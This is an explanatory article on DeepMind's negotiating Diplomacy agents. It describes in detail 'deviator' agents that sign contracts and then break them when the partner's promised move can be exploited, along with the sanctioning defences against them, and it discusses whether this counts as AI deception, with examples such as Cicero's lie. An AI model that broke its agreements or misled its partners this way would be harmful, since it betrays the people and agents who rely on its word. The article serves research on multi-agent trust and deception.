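2. Draw many candidate actions for France and many for Germany from the policy. For each country, find the action that is best for it if the other players act as in the samples.
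3. Put these two selfish actions together and estimate both countries' chances of winning. These are the initial no-deal baselines.
4. Rank each country's candidate actions by a mixture of its own and its partner's chance of winning, and keep the best few.
5. Combine each remaining French action with each remaining German one. Every combination is a possible contract. With ten actions on each side, there would be 100.
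6. Estimate both countries' chances of winning under each contract and calculate the Nash product.
7. Adjust the baselines for deals that either country could make with somebody else.
8. Propose the contract with the highest product over the adjusted baselines.

The ranking in step 4 is needed because the best action for a joint plan is often not the best selfish one. For a French action *c*, the score is

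(France's chance given *c*) + β × (q_F / q_G) × (Germany's chance given *c*),

where q_F and q_G are the two initial baselines and β is a number between 0 and 1. A higher β favours actions that help the partner. The ratio puts the two countries on a similar scale. If France's baseline is 15% and Germany's is 5%, the ratio is 3, so each point that Germany gains counts for 3β points.

This step may also discard some good plans because it evaluates each action separately, with everyone else following the ordinary policy. A French order to support an unusual German move is worth little unless Germany makes that move, so it may rank too low to reach step 5, where it would have been combined with the German move. The policy that suggests the candidates also learned from games without communication.

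Once all the proposals have been made, the agent calculates the Nash product of every contract that involves it. For each partner with whom at least one deal has a positive product, it selects the deal with the highest product. It then chooses whichever of these deals is best for itself. If no product is positive, it chooses the deal that is best for itself among those it estimates to be better than having no deal with that partner. Finally, it checks whether it would also accept the other proposal between the same two players.

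The agent uses the Nash product to choose which deal to seek with each partner, then chooses among the partners based on its own interest. This is more selfish than choosing the deal with the highest Nash product across all partners.

### What each side could get elsewhere

The initial baselines assume that if France and Germany fail to agree, neither will make a deal with anyone. This is often wrong, because Germany may be able to make a deal with Italy instead, which would give it less reason to accept a poor offer from France.

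Suppose in the example a deal with Italy would give Germany a 15% chance of winning. Germany's baseline should then be 15% instead of 12%. Deal A would leave Germany worse off than the deal with Italy, so France can rule it out. Deal B now gains France 5 points and Germany 1, a product of 5, and deal C gains them 2 and 3, a product of 6, so France should propose C. Germany gets better terms from France because it could go to Italy, even if it never does.

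But Italy's willingness to deal with Germany depends on Italy's own alternatives, which may include France. The agent therefore simulates several rounds of negotiations between all pairs of players before it sends any proposals. In each round, it finds the deal with the highest Nash product for every pair, given the current baselines. It then adjusts each player's baseline after comparing it with the best deal that player could make with someone else.

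Kramár and colleagues compare this with earlier work on bargaining in networks. In *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2010) studied players who can each trade with only one partner and must agree on how to split the profit. In one of their examples, a player can share 2 dollars with one neighbour or 1 dollar with another. Because the player could get up to 1 dollar from the second neighbour, only the other dollar is split equally with the first. The player gets 1.50 dollars, the first neighbour gets 0.50, and the second gets nothing.

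Players in this model reach such a result by repeatedly telling each other their best current alternative and revising it as new offers arrive:

new estimate = (1 − κ) × old estimate + κ × best current offer from another partner.

The damping factor κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, everyone switches fully to the latest offers at the same time, and Bayati and colleagues found that in some networks the estimates then swing back and forth. A smaller κ prevents this. With κ at one half, Germany's baseline in the example would rise from 12% to 13.5% in the first round and 14.25% in the second if the Italian offer stayed at 15%. Deal C would overtake deal B once the baseline passed about 14.7%. Kramár and colleagues also use a damping factor to stop the simulated players from switching partners back and forth.

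Bayati and colleagues proved that their process converges quickly whenever the network has a balanced outcome, in which no two players could both gain by switching to a deal with each other and each trading pair splits its surplus equally. Some networks have no balanced outcome. For example, if any two of three players can share a dollar, the player left out can always offer one of the others more than they currently get. Three neighbours in Diplomacy who each want an ally can be in the same position.

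The proof also assumes partners can divide their profit however they like. Diplomacy players cannot transfer part of their chance of winning to each other, and a deal between two of them usually affects the other players. The simulation in MBDS therefore has no comparable guarantee. It gives the agent an informed guess about its partner's alternatives, which is better than assuming the partner has none.

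### Results against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues measured how much negotiation helped by mixing negotiating and silent agents in the same games. They tried every combination from one negotiator with six silent agents to six negotiators with one silent agent, and played 10,000 games for each setting. They divided the average win rate of the negotiators by that of the silent agents, so a win-rate ratio of 1 means the two types did equally well.

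Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. In both protocols the advantage grew with the number of negotiators.

One reason is that more deals are possible. A lone negotiator has nobody to agree with, so it plays like a silent agent. Two negotiators form one pair, four form six pairs, and six form 15. If there is only one pair, its members may be on opposite sides of the board, like England and Turkey, and have little to offer each other for years. With more negotiators, an agent using Mutual Proposal can make peace with more of its neighbours. Under Propose-Choose, it still gets only one deal a turn but has a better choice of partners. Each silent agent also faces more opponents that can coordinate against it.

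The seven players share a fixed number of wins, so with six negotiators and one silent agent, a ratio of 2.49 means each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the games and the silent agent about 6.3%. The negotiators are only slightly above an equal share of 14.3%, and they could not average more than 16.7% even if the silent agent never won. The ratio is therefore high mostly because the silent agent does badly. For Mutual Proposal, the same calculation gives about 15.1% and 9.7%. With 10,000 games, the random error in the silent agent's win rate is only about half a percentage point, far too small to explain the difference between the protocols.

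If all seven players negotiated, each would again get an equal share, so being able to make contracts gives a player an advantage only over those who cannot. In terms of the invasion test described earlier, the first negotiator cannot do better than the six silent agents it plays against, but a silent agent does badly once negotiators are common.

### Why Propose-Choose gives a larger advantage

Kramár and colleagues attribute the larger advantage under Propose-Choose to its exact joint plans. A Propose-Choose contract fixes both a support order and the move it assists. France can promise to support a German army into a particular province in return for German support in Burgundy, and each can rely on the other's help that turn. A Peace contract only rules out attacks, some of which the two players would not have made anyway. The exact plans seem to matter more than the number of contracts,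 since a player can have six Peace contracts at once but only one under Propose-Choose.

The type of contract and the algorithm changed along with the protocol, so the comparison does not show that Propose-Choose is better in itself. Kramár and colleagues note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than Peace. For example, a contract in which each side had to support one of the other's units would offer some of the same benefits. Negotiators under Propose-Choose also knew which players were silent and left them out when choosing a partner, so they did not waste their one choice on an impossible deal.

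The negotiators had another advantage they would not have with human partners. Each predicted the others' behavior using the same networks and procedures the others used, so its estimates of what they would accept were probably unusually good. The negotiators could not ask questions, explain plans or discuss anything beyond the coming turn.

These agents' results may understate what negotiation can achieve, because their networks never learned from games with contracts. Kramár and colleagues suggest that agents that learned to choose moves and negotiate at the same time could be stronger. Even so, these agents gained a clear advantage from negotiating. Unlike the BANDANA entrants, which used rules of thumb, they could simulate a deal's consequences and estimate both sides' chances of winning.

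## Agents that break their contracts

A Baseline Negotiator cannot break a contract, because its program removes every forbidden action before it chooses its orders. Diplomacy players have no such restriction, so Kramár and colleagues next built agents without it. These agents have the same networks, the same two protocols and the same procedures for finding and accepting deals, but player *i* can still take any action in A_i(s) after signing a contract. R_i is now only the set of actions that its partner expects. An action outside R_i is a deviation, and the researchers use the term "deviator" for an agent that may deviate.

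A contract can create a temptation to break it, because a neighbour that expects peace can move its army away from the shared border, making the province it leaves easier to take.

The opponents in the first experiments are Baseline Negotiators, whose behavior tempts a deviator to break its contracts. They keep all their own contracts, plan their moves as if their partners will too, and don't record who has broken one. A Baseline Negotiator that loses a province to its partner in spring will sign with the same partner in fall if its simulations again predict a gain.

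### The Simple Deviator

The Simple Deviator negotiates exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does but ignores the resulting contracts when it chooses its orders. It runs Sampled Best Response (SBR) with its own unrestricted policy and predicts its partners' moves from their unrestricted policies, so it disregards their promises as well as its own.

The Simple Deviator breaks a contract only when the orders it would have chosen anyway fall outside R_i. It does not look for chances to betray other players. Under a Peace contract, which rules out only certain attacks, it may often comply by accident. A Propose-Choose contract fixes the order of every unit, so the agent complies by accident only if all its orders match, which is less likely the more units it has.

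Such an agent would not obviously do well. It gives the orders a silent agent would choose, and silent agents did badly against negotiators. It also wastes much of the help it receives, because a partner's support counts only if the supported unit makes the agreed move. But partners at peace with it do not attack it, and they plan their own moves assuming that it will keep its side of the agreement.

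### The Conditional Deviator

The Conditional Deviator also negotiates like a Baseline Negotiator, and without a contract it chooses its orders in the same way. If it has signed one or more contracts, it works as follows:

1. Draw samples of what the other players might do. For each partner, use the policy restricted by the contract, on the assumption that the partner will keep its word. For everyone else, use the unrestricted policy.
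2. Draw candidate actions from its own unrestricted policy, score each against the samples with the value function, and call the best one c*.
3. Draw the same number of candidates from its own restricted policy, which allows only actions that respect all its contracts. Score them against the same samples and call the best one c′*.
4. Play c* if its score is higher than that of c′*. Otherwise, play c′*.

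The difference between the two scores,

φ = Q(c*) − Q(c′*),

is the estimated immediate gain from deviating. The rule has no minimum, so an estimated gain of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. Some breaches must therefore result from sampling error, with c* looking slightly better than it is. Scoring both lists against the same samples limits this, as it does in ordinary SBR.

An agent with several Peace contracts decides about them all together, by comparing the best action it has found with the best action that honours every contract. The better of the two may break one contract, several or none, since the unrestricted policy also produces peaceful orders. Under Propose-Choose, step 3 is trivial because the contract permits only one action. The agent checks whether any other action it has sampled would be better than the one it promised, given the known orders its partner is about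 to carry out.

This test is hard for a contract to pass because the negotiating procedure chose the promised action partly to benefit the partner. Once the partner's move is certain, the agent can do better by dropping any part of the promise that helps only the partner.

### Freedom and knowledge

A Conditional Deviator that has signed a contract can still choose any legal action, and it has good information about what its partner will do. A Baseline Negotiator has the same information but keeps to the contract, while a Simple Deviator acts freely but ignores the information.

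It is a fall turn, when supply centres change hands. A French army is in Burgundy, next to a German army in Munich, a German centre. Burgundy also borders Belgium, an empty and unowned centre. France and Germany sign a Propose-Choose contract under which Germany's army will move from Munich to Tyrolia, where it can threaten Italy, and France's army will hold in Burgundy, leaving Belgium free for Germany to take later. The table shows France's estimated chance of winning, ignoring all other units, after each possible order.

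| French order | If the German army leaves Munich | If it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in Burgundy, as promised | 20% | 15% |
| Move to Belgium | 23% | 18% |
| Move to Munich | 28% | 15% |

If the German army stays, a French attack on Munich bounces and the French army remains in Burgundy, just as if it had held. If the German army leaves, France captures Munich and gains a centre that Germany loses.

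Suppose that without a contract, Germany's policy gives a one in five chance that the army will leave. Moving to Belgium is then worth 0.2 × 23 + 0.8 × 18 = 19% to France, attacking Munich is worth 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 15 = 17.6%, and holding is worth 16%, so France would move to Belgium. The contract is worth 20% if both sides keep it, so France has a good reason to sign even if it intends to comply.

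What happens next depends on the type of agent playing France:

- A Baseline Negotiator holds in Burgundy and gets 20%.
- A Simple Deviator repeats the calculation for a game without contracts and moves to Belgium. Because Germany does leave Munich, this is worth 23%.
- A Conditional Deviator predicts that Munich will be empty. It finds that the best action is worth 28% and the permitted one 20%, so φ is 8 points and it takes Munich.

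Of those 8 points, 3 come from being free to ignore the promise and 5 from knowing what Germany will do. A Baseline Negotiator couldn't use that knowledge here, because the contract leaves it only one action. Under a Peace contract, an honest agent can also use such knowledge, for instance by moving guards from a quiet border to somewhere else.

Germany's loss also raises the win-rate ratio, which increases when the deviator's victims do worse. Germany signed because it expected to gain, and it moved its army because it predicted that France would hold.

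### How often deviators win

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six deviators and filled the other seats with honest agents called Baseline Negotiators. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of agents. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators.

The Simple Deviator's advantage over agents that never break a contract is best read as smaller than the Conditional Deviator's. In the results section, the researchers describe the Simple Deviator's advantage only as significant, but give a two-to-threefold figure for the Conditional Deviator. In their summary, Bachrach and Kramár use "overwhelmingly" only for the Conditional Deviators' wins. In the introduction, the researchers write that even deviators that use "simple algorithms" win almost three times as often as agents that never break a contract. That phrase probably covers both types, since the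 Conditional Deviator's rule is also simple, but the threefold figure is best read as the Conditional Deviator's.

A ratio does not show directly how many games anyone wins. If each honest player wins a share *w* of the games and each of *k* deviators wins *r* times as many, the seven shares add up to 1:

k × r × w + (7 − k) × w = 1.

Each honest player therefore wins 1/(kr + 7 − k) of the games, and each deviator wins r/(kr + 7 − k). The next table applies these formulas to one, three and six deviators at both ends of the reported range.

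| Deviators in the game | Ratio of 2: each deviator | Ratio of 2: each honest player | Ratio of 3: each deviator | Ratio of 3: each honest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |

A single deviator with a ratio of 3 wins a third of its games, 19 percentage points more than an equal share of 14.3%, while each of the six honest players loses only about 3 points. With six deviators and the same ratio, each deviator wins barely more than an equal share, and the one honest player wins about one game in 19. Luck cannot explain advantages of this size over 10,000 games.

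By the invasion test described earlier, a ratio above 1 means that a deviator can invade a population of Baseline Negotiators, while a lone Baseline Negotiator cannot invade a population of deviators. If the ratio is above 1 for any number of deviators, an honest player always does better by becoming a deviator. Its share rises from below one seventh to above it, or to exactly one seventh if all the others already deviate.

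As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has an incentive to deviate, but here the group does no worse when all seven do. Seven deviators each win one seventh of their games, as seven honest agents would. Any harm from all of them breaking agreements could appear only in games against another type of player, such as silent agents.

Deviators also interfere with each other's plans. The Conditional Deviator is stronger than the Simple Deviator because it knows what its partner has agreed to do, but that knowledge is reliable only if the partner keeps the contract. When two Conditional Deviators sign a contract, each assumes the other will keep it, and both may be wrong. If Germany in the example also broke the contract and kept its army in Munich, the French attack would bounce, and France would end up with 15% instead of the 18% it could have had by moving to Belgium.

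The Simple Deviator gives up all information about its partners' moves and still beats agents that have it, which suggests that freedom of action is worth more than the information and coordination it gives up. The Conditional Deviator recovers the information and does far better. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the Conditional Deviator also scores two lists of candidate actions where the others score one. Under Mutual Proposal, this gives it up to twice as many actions to choose from, and a larger choice helps SBR even when no agent breaks a contract. Under Propose-Choose, the second list contains only the promised action, so the extra choice is negligible.

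The deviator probably gains much of its advantage because the other agents do not react to a breach. The only lasting effects are on the board, and they usually favour the deviator, which can betray the same partner again on the next turn.

### What the agents learned and what the researchers wrote

The deviators' skill at the game comes from policy and value networks that Anthony and colleagues trained through self-play without contracts. Kramár and colleagues kept both networks fixed, so neither changed when the agent broke a contract or another player broke one with it.

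The researchers wrote all the agents' rules for contracts, including the comparison in step 4 that decides whether to break one. No agent learned from experience that breaking contracts is advantageous. Even the Learned Deviator, a later agent that waits for a good moment, adds only two tuned numbers to these rules. The agents agree on moves and identify good deals through Restriction Simulation Sampling (RSS) and Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS), neither of which learns, although Nature Asia credits "the learning algorithm" in a press release.

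Training still matters in each breach. In the example, France attacks Munich only if its policy suggests the attack and its value function rates the resulting position highly. With a poor value function, an agent following the same rule would break the wrong contracts and might lose more games than it won. The researchers programmed the agent to break contracts when doing so looks profitable, but it relies on its trained networks to identify those opportunities.

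Because the value function was trained on games without contracts, its estimates don't reflect the harm of losing a partner's trust. This doesn't hurt a deviator playing Baseline Negotiators, because they keep trusting it after it breaks contracts. Against them, a deviator that maximises its estimated chance of winning one turn ahead is making nearly the right calculation, although it ignores what its partners might do later.

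### Whether this is deception

Other researchers commonly classify the experiment as an example of deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations, cites it alongside studies of poker and of Werewolf, a party game about hidden identities. Kramár and colleagues themselves write about risks from complex agents that can misrepresent their intentions. Whether these agents deceive depends on how one defines deception.

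Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, use a definition that requires no intention. It derives from the study of animal signals, where a harmless insect may profit from looking like a dangerous one without planning anything. A signal is deceptive on this account if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action gives the sender an actual or potential benefit.
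- The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief does not match the sender's own.

The first two conditions fit the deviators well. By signing, France leads Germany to predict that the French army will hold. Germany sensibly moves out of Munich, and France profits. The third condition is harder to apply, because it requires the sender to have a belief that differs from the receiver's. While it negotiates, a deviator evaluates each contract as if both sides will keep it, so France's program then contains the same forecast as Germany's, that the French army will stay in Burgundy. The forecasts differ only after the signing, when France searches for its best move.

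The same survey gives another test, for separating deception from errors that happen to benefit the system making them. A deceptive signal should recur in similar situations, cause the receiver to act as it does, and become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender. The deviators' contracts recur and affect their partners' moves. But a deviator is more likely to propose a contract when it would gain more from *keeping* it, and the 28% that France could get by taking Munich does not affect whether it signs.

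Definitions based on intention depend on this order of events. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) argues that a promise is a lie if and only if the speaker, when making it, does not intend to keep it or believes that it will not be kept. A mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week, and intends to try, is still lying if he thinks the damage is almost certainly too serious to fix in time. Marsili also tested such cases on native English speakers, who called both kinds of insincere promise lies.

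The Conditional Deviator resembles a person who makes a promise without thinking about whether to keep it and decides when the time comes. It has no plan to break the contract when it signs. It could often work out in advance that it would do so, since the board does not change between the negotiation and the move, but its program does not make that calculation. The Simple Deviator is odder, because anyone who reads its code can see that it will disregard whatever it signs, yet the agent never represents this fact. Marsili's test applies to speakers who have intentions and beliefs about their own conduct, and it is doubtful that either agent has any, so "breach of contract" describes what they do more accurately than "lying".

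*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) uses Meta's Cicero as evidence that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their makers try to prevent it. Meta had trained Cicero on messages selected for truthfulness, but in one game it explained an absence to a human player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. No programmer wrote that sentence or a rule calling for it, whereas DeepMind's deviators break agreements because of a rule that the researchers added to see what would happen.

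Still, the written rule arguably stands in for behavior that training would produce. An agent that learned from games with contracts, and was rewarded only for winning, would win more often by breaking contracts with trusting opponents. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to more wins more probable. Anthony and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2020. The size of the Conditional Deviator's advantage suggests that the incentive to break contracts would be strong.

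However, the experiment does not show how learning agents would respond to that incentive, because both the deviators and their victims followed fixed policies. If all seven agents had been learning at once, the honest ones might have stopped relying on contracts before any agent became skilled at exploiting them, and signing would then have achieved nothing. The experiment does show that breaking contracts gives an agent an advantage against players who never react. To gain it, the agent needs only a sound estimate of who is winning and one comparison, with no model of the victim's beliefs and no plan longer than a turn.

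An agent that did set out to deceive could probably gain more. A deviator loses almost nothing by signing a Peace contract, because it remains free to attack while its partner does not. It would do well to propose peace to every neighbour on every turn, yet the deviators propose it only when RSS predicts that they would gain from a peace that both sides kept. Under Propose-Choose, a deceptive France would look for the contract that moved the German army furthest from Munich while still appealing to Germany. DeepMind's deviators never search for such a contract and exploit only the opportunities that arise from honest negotiation.

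## Shunning and sanctioning those who break contracts

Because Baseline Negotiators never react to a broken contract, Kramár and colleagues built two agents that do. Both negotiate and move like Baseline Negotiators at first, and both always keep their own contracts. After every move, they check whether each partner *j*'s action was in R_j, the set of actions the contract allowed. If it wasn't, they change how they treat *j* for the rest of the game.

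After an agent *j* breaks a contract, Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with *j*. Sanctioning Agents also choose their moves partly to lower *j*'s chance of winning. If nobody breaks a contract, seven such agents play exactly as seven Baseline Negotiators would and keep the full benefit of negotiating.

### Refusing further contracts

Under Mutual Proposal, a Binary Negotiator never again proposes peace to the deviator. Under Propose-Choose, it never again chooses a contract between the two of them, whichever side proposed it. In both cases, it still picks the orders that give it the best chance of winning, and attacks the deviator only when that helps it win.

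In the earlier example, 5 of the 8 points that France gained by taking Munich came from knowing that the German army would leave. If Germany is a Binary Negotiator, France loses this advantage for the rest of the game. It has to guess Germany's orders, and Germany no longer empties a border province because of a French promise. Germany loses little by refusing contracts that France would have kept only when convenient.

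Once a deviator has betrayed all six Binary Negotiators, it is in the same position as a silent agent among six negotiators, which wins far less than an equal share of its games. But it keeps any centres it captured from them, and until it has betrayed everyone, it can still sign contracts with the rest. Losing one partner matters least under Propose-Choose, where a player can have only one contract a turn and can take the next best offer instead.

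Bachrach and Kramár call shunning "a mild reaction" for a related reason: it takes away the benefits of future contracts and nothing else.

### The sanctioning score

A Sanctioning Agent is, in their words, "an opponent with a grudge". Once player *j* has broken a contract with it, agent *i* no longer ranks its possible actions by its own chance of winning, V_i, but by

V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α is a number that sets how much weight the agent gives to harming the deviator. The agent estimates both chances with the same value function and the same samples of the other players' moves.

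Suppose the agent has three possible actions. The table gives both players' chances after each one, and the agent's score for three values of α. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Action | Agent's chance | Deviator's chance | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.20** | −0.10 | −5.80 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | **−0.04** | −4.22 |
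| C | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.19 | **−4.18** |

With α = 0, the deviator's chance of winning doesn't affect the score, and the agent picks A, as a Baseline Negotiator would. With α = 1, the value that Kramár and colleagues used, it picks B, giving up 0.02 of its own chance of winning to reduce the deviator's by 0.08. With α = 20, it picks C, giving up nearly all its own chance to reduce the deviator's by another 0.01. As α grows without limit, the agent's only aim becomes minimizing the deviator's chance of winning.

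In effect, α is the most points the agent will give up for each point the deviator loses. Action B loses the agent a quarter of a point for each point the deviator loses, so the agent prefers B to A whenever α is above 0.25. At α = 1, the agent accepts any exchange in which the deviator loses more points than the agent does.

The 10 points that the two players lose between them go to the other five, since the seven chances of winning add up to 1. If S is the sum of the other five players' chances, then V_j = 1 − V_i − S, and with α = 1 the score becomes

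V_i − V_j = 2V_i + S − 1.

Punishing one deviator is therefore the same as helping the five other players, with each of their points counting half as much as one of the agent's own. If the deviator is the agent's only serious rival, S is close to zero and the agent gives up almost nothing by punishing, because it gains whatever the deviator loses.

If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts the chances of all of them. When all six others have done so, their chances add up to 1 − V_i, so the score is 2V_i − 1. This ranks actions exactly as V_i does, so an agent that punishes all six equally chooses the same moves as it would without punishing anyone.

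The score also affects negotiations with third parties. Suppose France has betrayed Germany, and Germany estimates that peace with Italy would lower its own chance of winning by 1 percentage point but France's by 3, because Italian armies would turn west. Germany would propose this peace if it were a Sanctioning Agent, but not if it were a Baseline Negotiator. Under Propose-Choose, the score affects which contract the agent chooses but not which ones it proposes. Kramár and colleagues write that a player who breaks a contract with either kind of defensive agent never reaches another agreement with that agent in the same game.

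Economists have studied a less selective form of this preference. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) consider people competing for an item who, depending on their own payoff, try to lower their rivals' rewards. They look for allocation rules under which such people would willingly take part, answer truthfully and be unable to exploit the rules out of spite. If the rules must also be efficient, or must treat everyone alike, the only ones that qualify never give the item to anyone. A Sanctioning Agent avoids this damage by directing its hostility only at players who have broken a contract with it.

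### Results against Conditional Deviators

Kramár and colleagues tested both defences in games with one to six Conditional Deviators, under both protocols. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the two- to threefold advantage that the deviators had over Baseline Negotiators, and in some line-ups they won more often than the deviators. When there were few Binary Negotiators, the deviators could still win more often, but by a much smaller margin. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. In games with one to three deviators, where Sanctioning Agents were the majority of the seven players, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

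A single Conditional Deviator therefore cannot invade a population of Sanctioning Agents under the invasion test. The reversal applies to games where most players are sanctioners, so it does not show that a lone Sanctioning Agent would do well among six deviators or that sanctioning could spread from a few agents.

The next table shows why the majority matters. It gives the largest number of enemies each side can have and the number of pairs of defensive agents that can rely on each other's contracts.

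| Deviators in the game | Defensive agents that may turn on each deviator | Deviators that each defensive agent may turn on | Reliable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A lone deviator among six sanctioners can soon have six enemies and no partners, while the sanctioners keep coordinating with each other. When six deviators face one sanctioner, the sanctioner can lose all its partners, but each deviator loses only one. The deviators keep making agreements with each other because none of them reacts to a broken agreement.

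The majority also determines who benefits from punishment. In the example above, action B lowers the punisher's chance from 20% to 18% and the deviator's from 30% to 22%. If the other five players are all Sanctioning Agents, the combined chance of the six Sanctioning Agents rises from 70% to 78%. If these chances were win rates, the deviator's advantage would fall from 2.57 to 1.69, even though the punisher would be worse off. If some of the five are deviators, they get part of the gain.

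*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an experiment with language models, describes a second-order dilemma in which each player might prefer to leave enforcement to others and still share in the cooperation it produces. DeepMind's sanctioners cannot give in to this temptation because the researchers fixed α at 1, so the tests show how well punishment works among agents that are certain to carry it out.

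The DeepMind experiments do not show that punishment deters agents from breaking contracts. A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract whenever it sees the slightest immediate gain, so it provokes its partners early in the game. It then predicts their moves with the ordinary policy, which ignores their new goal, so it is likely to underestimate how often they will attack it. Deterrence requires an opponent that adjusts to the penalty, but the Conditional Deviator does not become more careful after losing games. Even opponents that are able to adjust may not do so. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a chance to punish low contributors, which raises cooperation among people, did not raise it among language-model agents of any size tested.

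### One breach, one penalty

Like a player who uses permanent punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Binary Negotiator has little reason to relent. A Sanctioning Agent does more than withdraw cooperation. It threatens an action that a player free to reconsider after the breach would not choose, so a rational opponent might doubt the threat. The threat is credible here only because the program always carries it out.

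Tit-for-tat would let the deviator return to cooperation after behaving well, but if nobody signs contracts with the deviator, it has no chance to prove itself by keeping one. A more forgiving agent would have to offer it a trial contract first. This would probably fail against a Conditional Deviator, which would keep the trial contract if it gained nothing by breaking it, and then break the next contract when it would gain from doing so.

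The penalty is also the same for every breach. Under Propose-Choose, an agent that changes one harmless order on a distant front is punished for the rest of the game, just as it would be for capturing a centre. After the first breach, a deviator faces no further penalty from that partner, so it has no reason to avoid further breaches.

Other researchers favour graded responses. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that agents learn to use incentives gradually, so that they can resist exploitation without starting an escalating conflict. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose three levels of exclusion for agents that collude, for example to fix prices. A platform would first keep an offender away from valuable transactions, then suspend it for a set period, and ban it permanently only for repeated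 or severe violations.

The lack of forgiveness does little harm in the game, because no agent breaks a contract by accident and the defensive agents never punish an innocent partner. If agents could misunderstand a contract or wrongly detect a breach, a mistake could make two honest agents enemies for the rest of the game.

### Victims act alone

Only the player whose contract was broken responds. If France betrays Germany, Germany does not warn Italy, and Italy continues to sign with France until France betrays it too. A deviator can therefore exploit each of six defensive agents once. If all six reacted to the first breach, it could exploit only one of them. The results probably understate what a coordinated defence could achieve.

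Third-party punishment, in which people punish an offence that did not harm them, is common among humans and may benefit the punisher. In a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues, participants sent more money to partners who had earlier punished somebody at their own expense, apparently because they saw this as a sign of trustworthiness. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reproduced the pattern with language-model agents, but only after adding a component that made them reason about their partner's past behavior. Without it, the agents trusted everyone equally. DeepMind's sanctioners gain no such trust, because the other agents keep no record of who has punished whom.

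Agents can also learn from each other which acts to punish. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a model by Vinitsky and colleagues in which every agent sees all the punishments in its group and trains a classifier to predict which acts the group punishes. Each agent receives an internal reward for punishing in line with that prediction. The review compares this to self-driving cars that learn the customs of a new town from other drivers' honking.

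Under shared enforcement, Germany might falsely accuse France of breaking a contract to turn the other five players against France. DeepMind's design avoids this problem because each agent acts only on its own experience.

### Enforcers that keep their word

Sanctioning Agents never break a contract to punish someone. For example, if Germany has made peace with Italy, it cannot move through an Italian supply centre to reach France. Under Propose-Choose, a contract with Italy fixes all of Germany's orders for the turn, so Germany can act against France only through its choice of contract.

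Sanctioning agents keep their agreements with other players while punishing one who broke a contract, which limits the punishment but keeps it from spreading. A defensive agent checks only whether an action was allowed, not why it was taken. If Germany broke its peace with Italy to punish France, Italy would begin to punish Germany, and the sanctioners would lose the reliable partnerships that give them their advantage.

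The researchers programmed this honesty into the agents, along with a willingness to accept losses in order to punish. Neither trait is easy to guarantee among agents that different people have built for their own purposes. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of language-model agents deliberated in 30 runs about what rules to adopt. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would administer. No group proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish each other.

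### Records and identities outside the game

Permanent exclusion is easy to program anywhere, but it is much harder to know when a contract has been broken and by whom. In Diplomacy, the players can check every action against the contract. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why this is harder when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Even in a standard form, each side can interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, which may not fit together into one account of what happened.

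They recommend agreed definitions, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a procedure for disputes in which both sides say their agent acted correctly. These measures help but do not restore perfect observation. For instance, an organisation can cryptographically sign a record of its agent's actions, but the signature proves only that the organisation vouched for the record, not that the actions took place.

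In one of their examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to 10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start of the negotiations, commits the company to more than 10,000. If the company tries to withdraw on the grounds that it never authorised the purchase, the seller sees a broken agreement. A seller that responded like a Sanctioning Agent would punish the company for an administrative error for as long as the two did business.

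Punishment also requires the offender to remain recognisable. Diplomacy players keep the same country until the game ends, but outside the game a software agent can reappear under another name. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%, and that nobody has settled when a modified agent counts as a new one. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. Someone who controls many identities can abandon one that has a bad record, or use the others to praise it.

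*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice such an agent faces. The agent's reputation consists of its ratings and the length of the record behind them, and both attract business. In each period, the agent can deal honestly and preserve its reputation, or take a share of the value customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. If it can return to business quickly and cheaply, the threat of losing its reputation may not keep it honest.

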